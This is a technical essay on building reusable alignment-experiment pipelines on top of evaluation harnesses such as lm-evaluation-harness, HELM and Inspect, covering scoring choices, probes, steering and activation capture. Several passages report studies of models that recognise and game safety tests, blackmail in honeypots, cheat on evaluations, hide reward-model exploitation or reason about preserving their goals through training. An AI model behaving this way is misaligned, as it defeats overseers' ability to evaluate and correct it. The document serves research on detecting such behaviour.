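# Lessons for alignment pipelines from evaluation harnesses such as lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect

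## What evaluation harnesses do, and what alignment experiments need beyond them

An evaluation harness is software that runs many tests on many language models through one code path and records the results. Researchers built the best-known ones to measure abilities, such as how well a model answers exam questions, writes code or solves mathematics problems. People who work on alignment, the study of whether AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, similarly want to rerun experiments that worked on older models on newer ones. Harnesses already solve a good part of that problem, though how much depends on whether the experiment needs only a model's text or has to access the model's internals or train it.

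### Three harnesses

Research groups used to write their own test scripts, which scored models in different ways. For a multiple-choice question with options A to D, one script checks which letter the model gives the highest probability, another compares the probabilities of the four full answers, and a third searches the model's free-form reply for a letter. All three methods are defensible, but the same model can get a different score from each. Prompt wording adds further differences, so a gap between two published scores could come from the models or just from the scripts. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, a paper from the research group EleutherAI, gives three reasons for its software: models are sensitive to the set-up, methods are hard to compare, and results are hard to reproduce.

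Evaluation harnesses separate tasks from backends, so that any task can run on any backend. A task specifies a test's data, how prompts are built from the data, and how answers are scored. A backend is the code that runs a model in response to the harness's requests. It may call a company's hosted service or run the model locally with a library such as Hugging Face Transformers or vLLM, an engine built for speed. Ten tasks and twenty models can then be combined in two hundred ways without a separate script for each.

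EleutherAI developed lm-evaluation-harness out of three years of experience testing language models. It is the usual choice for running standard academic benchmarks on models with public weights. According to its documentation, *LM Evaluation Harness*, it includes more than 60 benchmarks with hundreds of subtasks, and users start a run with one command naming a model and a task.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) created HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Percy Liang and colleagues described in a 2023 paper. It is called holistic because it measures qualities such as efficiency, bias and toxicity as well as accuracy. HELM includes a web page for reading individual prompts and responses, and CRFM uses HELM to publish leaderboards, including some for medicine and finance. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026.

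Inspect dates from May 2024 and was built by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI systems. Its users can build tests in which a model holds a long conversation, calls tools, or works as an agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Its backends, called model providers, include hosted services and local models. Other Python packages can extend Inspect, which is important for experiments its designers did not plan for.

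### What happens inside the model

A harness normally sends text to a model and gets back either text or the probabilities of particular pieces of text. Many alignment experiments depend on what happens inside the model between input and output.

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand entries long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, there is one running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream. Simplified, the step from one layer to the next is

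h(l+1, t) = h(l, t) + f_l( h(l, 1), …, h(l, t) )

where h(l, t) is the residual stream at token position t as it enters layer l, and f_l is whatever layer l computes from that position and the ones before it. Because each layer only adds to the vector, information that an early layer wrote there can survive to a late one. That is one reason why researchers so often choose the residual stream as the place to look. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token that could come next.

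One such trip through the layers is called a forward pass. To write a reply, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again, so a reply of two hundred tokens takes about two hundred passes. The numbers the network computes during a pass, including the residual stream, are its activations. The program normally discards them after use. To keep them, a researcher attaches a hook, which is code that reads the activations at a chosen point in the model and can also change them.

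The weights, by contrast, are the numbers inside each f_l that the model learned in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. In each of many training steps, the program shows the model some text, measures the error in its predictions, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A full checkpoint of a large model takes up a lot of disk space, so many fine-tuning runs freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones, called a LoRA adapter, which the researcher can store and load separately.

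### Three kinds of access

A black-box experiment needs only a model's text outputs or token probabilities, so it can run on closed models offered through a hosted service. Existing harnesses suit such experiments well. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, in simulated scenarios where each acted as a research assistant inside an AI company. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research and how well the models could tell a test from real use.

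A model's text alone is weaker evidence in an alignment test than in a capability test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment test has to establish whether the model will misbehave when it gets the chance. A model that recognises the test may behave well only for that reason, and its text may not reveal this. A model can also answer a dangerous request with something that looks harmful but is deliberately wrong, and a judge who reads only the answer will count the attack as successful.

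A white-box experiment reads or changes a model's activations or weights. Its two basic tools are the probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect some property, and steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations to change behaviour. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) combines the two ideas. It uses a probe for test awareness, the model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and then adds the probe's direction to the model's parameters, or subtracts it, to strengthen or weaken that recognition. Safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and even the sign of the change differed between models. Such experiments need open weights, or access from inside the company that holds them.

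A training-based experiment trains or fine-tunes the model and then measures what changed. Some of these experiments produce a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw so that they can study it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released such a model and its training datasets. The model exploits biases in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training, and conceals that it does so. In the study they replicated, four human teams investigated a model with this flaw to uncover its hidden objective. The datasets let an outside team try to give the same flaw to a newer model, rather than only test the released one.

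Some experiments need every sort of access at once. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write Python type hints (optional labels in computer code) when under evaluation and to leave them out in deployment. The training begins with further pretraining on documents that describe this behaviour. A steering vector then suppresses the type hints, and the model acts as if it were deployed. Type hints suit this design because they are harmless and easy to count, and the researchers know in advance which behaviour belongs to which setting. A harness can count the type hints but would need other tools for the training and the steering.

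### Why anyone reruns an alignment experiment

In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, UK AISI reports that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, but no clear trend with capability. How much a model cheated depended on how its developer had trained it, which a tester usually does not know in advance. These results give little support for predicting the next model's misbehaviour from its capability and a few measurements of older models.

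In 2026 Read and colleagues on the institute's Model Transparency Team put open-weight models through honeypots, staged situations that give a model an opening to misbehave. One was a blackmail scenario written by Anthropic. For each run, they recorded whether the model resorted to blackmail and whether its written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test. Comparing blackmail rates with and without such a remark separates evaluation awareness, which is only recognising the test, from evaluation gaming, which is acting differently because of it. Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, mentioned a possible test in roughly a quarter of its runs and committed blackmail at similar rates either way, so it showed awareness without much sign of gaming. GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, did show signs of gaming. They did not find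 the same phenomenon in smaller models.

GLM-5 was also a very recent model, released by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University in February 2026. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), presents it as the strongest open-source model on a range of agentic, reasoning and coding benchmarks. A team that had developed its honeypots on a small model, as most would to save money, could have concluded that there was nothing to find.

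Small models might recognise more tests than their transcripts show. Researchers can only count the awareness that a model puts into words, and *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, since a model may be aware of a test without saying so in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the ability to recognise a test grows with size within open-weight model families, which fits what Read and colleagues saw. But it also cites a warning that probes for this ability can pick up the format of the prompt instead.

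The second caution is that small changes in the set-up can make the effect vanish. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models on similar scenarios and found almost no voiced awareness in most of them. Awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and it disappeared even in capable models when the researchers deleted certain instructions about the model's own reasoning from the system prompt. Kimi K2.5 voiced awareness in only about 7% of runs in a different scenario, about an email on funding. So a rerun on a new model has to keep such details fixed, or the comparison is of little use.

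Researchers also disagree on how much evaluation awareness affects behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against voiced awareness made it more likely to misbehave in some honeypots. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or removed voiced awareness in open-weight reasoning models and saw at most small effects on the answers. Both findings could be right, since the effects of steering differ so much between models, in which case the effect of awareness has to be measured separately for each model.

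Tests of the GLM family have the same problem as private test scripts, in that their results are hard to compare because nobody kept running the same experiment. After Read and colleagues had tested GLM-5, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research tested its successor, GLM 5.1, with Neo's own version of Anthropic's scenarios. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that GLM 5.1 scored 39% on Neo's measure of evaluation awareness, against 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In October, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, reported that GLM-5.3 reasoned about how its present actions might shape later training. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests. They had not tried to elicit it, and the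 test environments mentioned neither training nor future models. The three GLM versions went through three different procedures in eight months, so nobody can tell from the results whether the family's awareness of tests rose or fell.

Højmark and Newman also want researchers to study reasoning of this kind over the course of training as well as at the end. They consider it most worrying during training, because a model could use it to keep its goals from changing. A test run once per release cannot track this, and outside teams can study it during training only if the developer shares intermediate checkpoints. When a developer publishes a model from both before and after a training stage, anyone can make a coarser comparison. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* does so for four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning.

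### A running example

Suppose a small team wants a standing experiment, one it can rerun on each new open-weight model without changing what it measures. The example is invented, but both parts of the experiment resemble work that alignment researchers do.

Part (a) is a deception probe. The team has a fixed set of transcripts, some honest and some deceptive, with labels. It runs the new model over each transcript, reads the residual stream at one layer with a hook, and averages the vectors over the tokens of the answer. That leaves a single vector h per transcript. It then fits a classifier

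p(deceptive) = σ( w · h + b )

where w holds one learned number for each entry of h, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The test uses transcripts of a different kind from the training set, because a probe that has merely learned the format of the prompts would otherwise look excellent. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive transcript above a random honest one; 0.5 is guesswork.

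The team cannot reuse last season's probe on the new model. The new residual stream may have a different width, in which case the probe's weight vector w would have the wrong dimension. Even if the widths match, the same direction may not represent the same thing in both models. The team therefore fits a new probe for each model, using the same data and fitting procedure.

Part (b) is a narrow fine-tune followed by a broad test. The team fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples of one bad habit, such as writing code with security holes that the accompanying text does not mention. It then asks the original and fine-tuned models a wide range of questions unrelated to code, scores both sets of answers in the same way, and compares the scores. If the fine-tuned model has also become worse at, say, giving honest advice, the narrow training has affected behavior unrelated to code, an effect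 that researchers call emergent misalignment. Any of the three harnesses can handle the questions, but a harness takes a finished model as input, and here the team has to train one first. Training again with a different random seed produces a slightly different model.

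## Separating the task from the model

The broad questions in part (b) of the running example are the same for every model, so the team should be able to write them once. All three harnesses allow this, but each divides the work between task and model at a different point. That point determines how much new code a new model requires and which differences between models can unintentionally affect the scores.

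### Three places to draw the line

In lm-evaluation-harness, a task is usually a short file in YAML, a plain-text format made of field names and values. A file for a multiple-choice test could look like this:

```yaml
task: cell_biology
dataset_path: our_team/cell_biology
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "{{question}} Answer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{options}}"
doc_to_target: "{{correct}}"
metric_list:
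  - metric: acc
  - metric: acc_norm
```

The second line points to a table of questions. The three `doc_to` fields turn each row into a prompt, a list of possible answers and the correct answer. The harness fills the double braces with values from the row's columns. The file does not mention a model.

In EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, the harness then turns each row into one or more requests, sends them to the backend and collects the raw responses. Filters clean up the responses, for instance by extracting a single letter from a sentence. Finally, the harness scores each response against the correct answer, merges repeated attempts at the same question and averages the scores over all questions.

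According to EleutherAI's *Custom Model Backend*, a backend needs three methods, one for each type of request:

- `loglikelihood` takes a prompt and a continuation. It returns the log-probability of the continuation, and a yes or no for whether the model would produce exactly that continuation if it chose its most probable token at every step.
- `loglikelihood_rolling` takes a single text and returns the log-probability of all of it.
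- `generate_until` takes a prompt and some settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing tokens). It returns the text that the model writes before it reaches a stop string or a length limit.

A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean likelier text. For a continuation y after a prompt x, the backend adds up one term per token of y:

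log P(y | x) = Σ log p(y_i | x, y_0, …, y_{i−1})

A `loglikelihood` request takes one forward pass, because a transformer predicts the next token at every position at once. In a multiple-choice task, the harness sends one request per option and takes the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. If the options are single tokens, such as the letters A to D, the backend can read all four values from the same pass.

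A team can also write its own object with these three methods and pass it directly to the harness, as EleutherAI's *Python API* shows. This is useful for testing a model the team has altered in memory, for example by steering it.

HELM splits a task into two parts. A Scenario holds the inputs and reference answers, and an Adapter turns them into requests, setting the prompt format, the number of worked examples and the temperature. An Executor sends the requests to the model, a Metric computes scores from the results, and a Runner drives all of these steps. Stanford CRFM's *Code Structure*, which CRFM has flagged as out of date, sorts the program's parts into specifications, states and controllers. A person writes the specifications, such as the choice of Scenario and Adapter. The program generates the states, such as the list of requests and the model's replies, and can save them to disk.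 The controllers are the code that carries out the steps, and the program does not save them. A researcher who thinks of a better metric can apply it to the saved replies without running the model again.

Because the Adapter is separate, the same questions can be put to a model in several ways. CRFM has done this with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a widely used exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) explains that HELM now has the model write the letter of its answer, whereas older versions compared probabilities. This changed the measurement, although the questions and the benchmark's name stayed the same.

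Inspect, which UK AISI develops with the company Meridian Labs, builds a task from a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver produces an answer, and the scorer grades it. The user names the model on the command line, so the task file again contains no model. A solver can call the model once, or it can use the reply to determine the next step. One of the institute's tutorials has a solver that adds a hint to the conversation only if the model's reply includes a request for one.

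lm-evaluation-harness and HELM normally prepare their requests before the model sees any of them. This is faster because a backend can sort the requests by length and process similar ones together, but it is awkward for tests in which the second message depends on the first reply. The honeypots that Read and colleagues used, and most tests of models acting as agents, fit Inspect's design better. The broad questions in part (b) would work in any of the three.

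### One question, several verdicts

One question from MMLU concerns how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The correct answer is A, through transporter proteins called GLUT4. The others are B, only in the presence of insulin; C, via hexokinase; and D, via monocarboxylic acid transporters. Suppose a model produces the following values, which are invented:

| Option | Log-probability of the letter | Log-probability of the full answer text | Length in characters | Full answer, per character |
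|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | −2.1 | −11.1 | 37 | −0.30 |
| B | −2.6 | −10.2 | 31 | −0.33 |
| C | −3.0 | −8.0 | 14 | −0.57 |
| D | −3.4 | −16.2 | 36 | −0.45 |

The YAML file above makes lm-evaluation-harness compare the full answer texts. The metric `acc` uses the raw sums, so the model's answer is C, which is wrong. Every extra token adds a negative number to the sum, which gives C an advantage because it is short. The metric `acc_norm` divides each sum by the answer's length in bytes, which for plain English equals its length in characters, and the answer becomes A. If the team edits the file so that the prompt lists the options and the model only has to supply a letter, the harness compares the first column of numbers and again gets A.

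HELM's current method has the model generate text. Suppose the most likely next token is the word "The", with a log-probability of −0.4, or a probability of about 67%, against 12% for A. The model then writes "The", and a metric that expects the letter A gives no credit, although A was the most probable of the four options.

In Inspect, the `multiple_choice` solver presents the options and asks for a letter, and the `choice` scorer checks the letter in the reply. If the model can write more than a letter, it might continue "The transporter GLUT4 carries glucose into the cell, so the answer is A", and get the point if the scorer finds the letter. It might also answer B, even if A ranked highest before it started writing.

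None of these results is a bug. Comparing option probabilities shows which of four answers the model rates most likely, while scoring its written answer also tests whether it can follow the format. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* recommends probabilities for small models and for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, because such models can give the right answer the highest probability even when they would fail to write it. An alignment experiment usually concerns what a model does when someone uses it, which favours scoring written answers. Probabilities are the better choice for a standing experiment that also has to cover small or early models, because a low score on written answers may only mean that the model did not follow the instructions.

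### N + M pieces of code

Writing a separate script for every pairing of N tasks and M models takes N × M scripts. If all tasks use the same few types of request, each task needs one definition and each model one backend, for a total of N + M pieces of code. For the ten tasks and twenty models mentioned earlier, that is 30 pieces instead of 200, and adding a twenty-first model takes one new piece instead of ten. Often it takes none, because one backend built on Hugging Face Transformers can run most models with public weights. Hosted services take a little more work. In EleutherAI's *API Model Backend*, the programmer writes the code that builds a request and reads log-probabilities from the reply, while the harness handles batching, caching and retries.

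The saving depends on keeping the set of requests small. Each type of request needs its own code in every backend that supports it, so R types across M backends need up to R × M methods. Lighteval, another harness, has a similarly short list. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* lists `loglikelihood`, `loglikelihood_rolling`, a method for generating text and one for the probabilities of single tokens. A request for the residual stream at layer 20 would be a new type, and most hosted services could not answer it.

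Many model services do not reveal log-probabilities, so a task that compares options by probability cannot run on them. A team could switch to scoring generated text for those models only, but it would then be comparing two different measurements. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* cites evidence that the two scoring methods give different results on multiple-choice tests. A team that may later want to include a closed model should therefore score generated text from the beginning.

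### Where the separation leaks

A task that mentions no model can still depend on one, most often because of the chat template. Developers train chat models on conversations with special markers around each turn, and a model may behave oddly without them. But if a task's prompt ends in "Answer:" so that the next token should be a letter, wrapping the prompt as a user's message puts several markers between "Answer:" and the model's first token. A probability measured after those markers is no longer the one the task was designed to measure. In lm-evaluation-harness, a backend needs three more methods to support templates. EleutherAI notes that without them, the harness cannot apply a template or add a system instruction.

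Tokenisation causes subtler problems. Many tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so " A" is one token. If the prompt ends in a space and the answer is "A", the model receives a sequence that was rare in its training data. lm-evaluation-harness avoids most such cases by moving any space at the end of a prompt to the start of the answer. *Lessons from the Trenches* adds that tokenising the prompt and answer separately, then joining the results, does not always give the same tokens as tokenising the whole text at once.

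Task authors often choose stop strings and length limits to suit the models they have at hand. A base model tends to invent another question after answering the first, so an author may tell the harness to stop at the first line break. A chat model that puts a line break before its answer would then return an empty reply. Models that write out their reasoning cause further problems, because a length limit that was generous for a short answer may cut them off before they reach one, and a filter that takes the first answer letter it finds may pick up the B in "option B looks tempting, but". In the honeypots, reasoning text is itself the evidence of evaluation awareness, so two models will seem to differ if one backend discards that text and the other keeps it.

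The grader can also depend on the model under test. In the Inspect tutorial from UK AISI, a model grades answers that are too free-form for simple matching, and by default that is the model under test. In part (b) of the running example, the original model and the one that has just learned a bad habit would each grade their own answers, so a difference between their scores could come from the answers or from the grading.

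I suggest putting facts about the model in the backend, and choices that affect what the experiment measures in the task.

 

| Setting | In the backend | In the task |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The template's exact text | Whether to apply one, and any system instruction |
| Tokenisation | The tokeniser and the special tokens it adds | Which characters count as the answer, including a leading space |
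| Stopping | The model's own end-of-turn marker | Stop strings and the length limit |
| Reasoning text | How to tell reasoning from the final answer | Whether the scorer reads the reasoning |
| Grader | The connection to the grading model | Which model grades, and its instructions |

Some models will still need an exception. When Stanford CRFM ran MMLU in 2024, it used the same prompts for every model except Anthropic's Claude. Such an exception does little harm if it is defined in the task, where anyone comparing scores will see it, but inside a backend it would look like a property of the model.

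### MMLU: one exam, three scores

In 2023 Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using lm-evaluation-harness. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on the MMLU exam there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the same models' scores on three implementations of MMLU, which were the versions in lm-evaluation-harness and HELM and the original code from the exam's creators at Berkeley. LLaMA 65B, the largest model, scored 63.7% in HELM and 48.8% in lm-evaluation-harness.

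| Model | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness | Original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9% | 34.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 26.2% |

The prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM opened with a line naming the subject, while the harness left that line out and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM checked the letter the model generated, and the harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, each with its letter in front.

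No fixed correction would convert one column into another, because the harness scored LLaMA 65B 15 points lower and GPT-NeoX-20B almost 8 points higher. It also ranked Falcon 40B above LLaMA 65B. The prompt and the scoring rule changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A bug may also have affected the scores. In a Hugging Face discussion, a user relayed an explanation that a tokenisation problem in that version of the harness had put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. The harness's developers then changed its MMLU task to resemble the original code, and the scores became consistent.

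A score can agree with the original code's and still misrepresent a model's ability. Hugging Face pointed out that comparing only the four answer letters helps weaker models, since it rules out every other reply. The choice of prompt also affects models differently. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* compared prompts that list lettered options with prompts that give only the question, where the text of each answer is scored. Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4% when the options were in the prompt, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to guessing. GPT-NeoX-20B was failing to follow the format, so a researcher who saw only the 26.6% could have wrongly concluded that it knew almost no science.

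For a standing experiment, it matters less which of these rules the team picks than that the rule stays fixed.

### Perplexity: one loss, two numbers

The MMLU scores came from different procedures. Perplexity shows that two numbers can differ even when the model, the text and every probability are the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and lower is better:

perplexity = exp( L / n )

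Here L is the summed negative log-probability of the text, and n is the number of units in it. The formula does not define the unit.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026), a project to store evaluation results in one shared format, gives an example using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the same total log-likelihood, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 when the total is divided by the number of tokens and 8.79 when it is divided by the number of words. The first convention comes from a script for GPTQ, a model compression method, and the second from lm-evaluation-harness. Researchers use this test to check whether compression has damaged a model, so anyone who compared a compressed model's 8.79 with a published 5.47 would wrongly conclude that compression had seriously damaged it.

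*Multiscale Byte Language Models* derives the conversion between the two:

word perplexity = (token perplexity)^(tokens / words)

For Llama-2-7B, the two published figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word. But the ratio depends on the text as well as the tokeniser. On a collection of books, *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) counted 5,106,780 Llama tokens and 3,007,061 words, or about 1.70 tokens per word. At that ratio, a token perplexity of 5.47 would become a word perplexity of about 18.

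The unit also affects comparisons between models. In the same example, OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, has a perplexity of 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word. This is twice Llama-2-7B's perplexity per token, but only 1.4 times its perplexity per word. Llama's tokeniser splits the text into more pieces, each easier to predict, so measuring per token makes Llama look better by comparison.

According to *Megatron-LM* (2019), WikiText came already split into words, and earlier work had divided by the number of those words when computing perplexity. lm-evaluation-harness reports perplexity per word and per byte, both of which are comparable across tokenisers. The handling of long texts can still affect the result. The harness splits them into separate windows of the model's maximum input length, and the first tokens of each window are hard to predict because little or nothing comes before them.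 Models that accept longer inputs need fewer windows, so they get a small advantage.

The task therefore has to contain the metric's whole definition, not just a name such as "perplexity" or "accuracy". *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) divides each option's log-probability by the option's length in tokens on two multiple-choice tests, and by its length in characters on a third. Both rules are reasonable, but a harness that applied one of them to all three tests would not reproduce the paper's results. The definition also has to include the averaging method, because on MMLU the average over all questions differs by several points from the average of the 57 subject scores.

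Part (b) of the running example has its own denominator problem. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers 100 broad questions, and the grader finds 10 harmful answers and 40 that make no sense. The rate of harmful answers is 10% of all answers, or about 17% of those that make sense. Either figure is defensible. But fine-tuning may leave one model more incoherent than another, so a team that changes the denominator between models could report a rise in misalignment when only the share of incoherent answers has risen.

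The probe in part (a) depends on a similar choice, because the team averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens. A chat template may add markers after the answer, and a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it. The task should define the answer by its first and last characters in the text, and the backend should find the matching token positions for each new model.

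## Getting activations through a harness

Part (a) of the running example needs one activation vector per transcript, but none of the three request types in lm-evaluation-harness returns one. `generate_until` returns text, and the two log-probability requests return numbers that the model computes after its last layer. To keep tasks separate from backends, the team has to add new request types, including one that reads the residual stream for probes and one that adds a vector to the residual stream during generation for steering.

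### Two more requests

As methods of a backend, the new requests could look like this:

```python
def activations(self, text, layers, positions):
    # returns one vector for each layer and position

def generate_steered(self, prompt, settings, vector, layers, scale, positions):
    # returns text, as generate_until does
```

`activations` runs the model over a text and returns h(l, t) for each layer l and token position t in the request. In part (a), the request covers one layer and the tokens of the answer. If the answer has 200 tokens and the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide, the backend returns about 820,000 numbers, which the task averages over the tokens into one vector of 4,096. One forward pass is enough because the transcripts already exist.

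`generate_steered` changes the residual stream before the next layer reads it:

h′(l, t) = h(l, t) + α · v,  for every position t in P

Here v is the steering vector, α is its scale and P is the set of positions steered. The definition has to include P because steering only the prompt is a different intervention from also steering every new token.

It also has to specify how layers are numbered. In the formula from the first section, h(l, t) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, so a hook on that layer's output reads h(l+1, t). Two backends with different conventions would return activations from neighbouring layers for the same layer number. A probe would probably work on both, so nobody would notice the mismatch.

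Both requests take a few lines in ordinary PyTorch, the library in which most researchers run models. *Implementing activation steering* replaces one layer with a wrapper that saves the layer's output and adds a vector if the researcher has set one. Its example vector is the activation for "Love" minus the activation for "Hate" at layer 5. The documentation of steering_vectors, a Python library, recommends hooks instead, because wrappers change the model's structure and have to be rewritten for every type of layer.

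### Declaring access

No backend can answer these requests for a closed model behind a hosted service, and many backends for open models can't either. A harness could handle this by having each experiment declare the access it needs and each backend declare the access it offers, then comparing the two before loading a model. This scheme combines two existing designs, and none of the three harnesses has it in this form.

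lm-evaluation-harness has a simple version for text. EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* lists the request types each backend supports. These determine which tasks the backend can run.

*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) extends the idea to a model's internals by building probes, steering and similar methods into vLLM. A developer specifies whether the method reads or writes, what condition triggers it, and which layers and which part of each layer it uses. A compiler then rejects any method that targets a part the model does not expose. It also rejects a method that changes layer 12 depending on a condition computed at layer 15, since the model reaches layer 12 first.

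For part (a), the two declarations could look like this:

```yaml
# in the task
needs:
  - read: residual_stream
    layers: one
    positions: answer

# in the backend
offers:
  - text
  - log_probabilities
  - read: residual_stream
  - add: residual_stream
```

If something the probe needs is missing, the harness should record "not run: no access to the residual stream" instead of a zero or an empty cell. The broad questions in part (b) need only text, so the harness could still run them on a closed model where it can't run the probe.

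A backend's features can depend on the model. In Blum and colleagues' system, someone has to place the hooks by hand for each new architecture, so a backend may support steering for older models but not for new ones.

A backend's declaration may also be wrong. If a capture hook fails to run, the program crashes because the activations are missing, but a steering hook that fails to run causes no error. The model writes ordinary text, and the team concludes that steering had no effect. A backend should therefore have to pass a short test before declaring that it can steer, such as showing that a very large vector changes the output.

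### Why "hook and save" fails in fast engines

In Hugging Face Transformers, a hook receives a table of activations with one row of tokens for each prompt. Engines such as vLLM and SGLang are much faster because they rearrange the work, but this means a hook no longer receives that table. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company, which studies the internals of AI models, modified SGLang to get activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire wanted the activations to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts. To collect them, it had to deal with four optimisations.

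With continuous batching, the engine starts new prompts without waiting for the current batch to finish. At each pass, it joins tokens from whichever requests are ready into one long list. If three transcripts contribute 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the hook receives 12 vectors with no markers between transcripts.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes sample code for vLLM that saves the last vector in a layer's output. This works for one prompt at a time, but with three it would save only the last vector of the third. When a layer returns two tensors, the code keeps only the first. According to *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, vLLM keeps the hidden state and the residual separately, and the full residual stream is their sum. If a layer returns that pair, the sample code saves only part of the stream.

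**Chunked prefill.** Prefill is the stage in which the model reads the prompt. Engines split long prompts into chunks, so a 10,000-token transcript may take several passes. If the answer spans two chunks, a hook that averages activations within each pass returns two partial averages.

A trillion-parameter model does not fit on one GPU, so it has to be sharded across several. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and computes part of the result, and the GPUs then combine their parts. A hook gets a fragment if it runs before this step and the same vector on every GPU if it runs after. Goodfire reads the residual stream after this step, so its code never has to assemble fragments.

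Other internals are harder to read this way. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) records the inputs to attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. The model was split over two GPUs, so each GPU saved its own share of the attention heads (the units that run in parallel within attention), and the researchers joined the two files afterwards.

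An engine can record the GPU operations of a forward pass as a **CUDA graph** and replay them without going back to Python. A normal hook is Python code, so it does not run during the replay. The simplest fix is to turn the recording off, as *Detecting Safety Training Modification* does. Goodfire also ran without CUDA graphs, because they mostly speed up decode and its model only read existing text. Part (a) is also all prefill, so the team could do the same.

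*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) keeps CUDA graphs on and captures activations inside the recorded graph. It checks this fast version against simpler ones in Transformers and in vLLM without CUDA graphs. That is a sensible check for any team that moves a probe to a faster backend.

Copying activations off the GPU can also slow the model down. Goodfire's code copies them to a reserved area of GPU memory and puts a short record of their origin in a queue. A separate thread moves the data to ordinary memory, and another sorts the vectors by transcript, works out each token's position and writes everything to disk. The pipeline processes 14,000 tokens a second on a node of eight GPUs, so ten nodes need about six hours for 3 billion tokens. Goodfire estimates that a naive approach on the same hardware would take closer to a week.

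### vLLM-Lens, an Inspect backend for activations

UK AISI released vLLM-Lens in April 2026 as a plugin for vLLM, so users do not need a modified copy of the engine. According to *vLLM-lens*, the project's page on the Python package index, installing the package also registers it with Inspect as a model provider. Users write `vllm-lens/` instead of `vllm/` before a model's name, and Inspect tasks that need only text should run as before.

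A call that needs activations carries extra options:

```python
config = GenerateConfig(
    max_tokens=1,
    extra_body={"extra_args": {"output_residual_stream": [20]}},
)
output = await model.generate(messages, config=config)
acts = output.metadata["activations"]["residual_stream"]
```

The plugin then does three things:

1. It reads the options and, if necessary, installs hooks in vLLM's workers, which are usually one process per GPU. It also sends the workers any steering vectors.
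2. During each pass it looks up which tokens belong to which request. vLLM keeps this information itself, as a list of boundaries and a list of request IDs. For the three transcripts above, the boundaries would be 0, 5, 8 and 12. If only the second transcript asked for layer 20, the plugin saves rows 5 to 7, and if only the first asked for steering, it adds the vector to rows 0 to 4.
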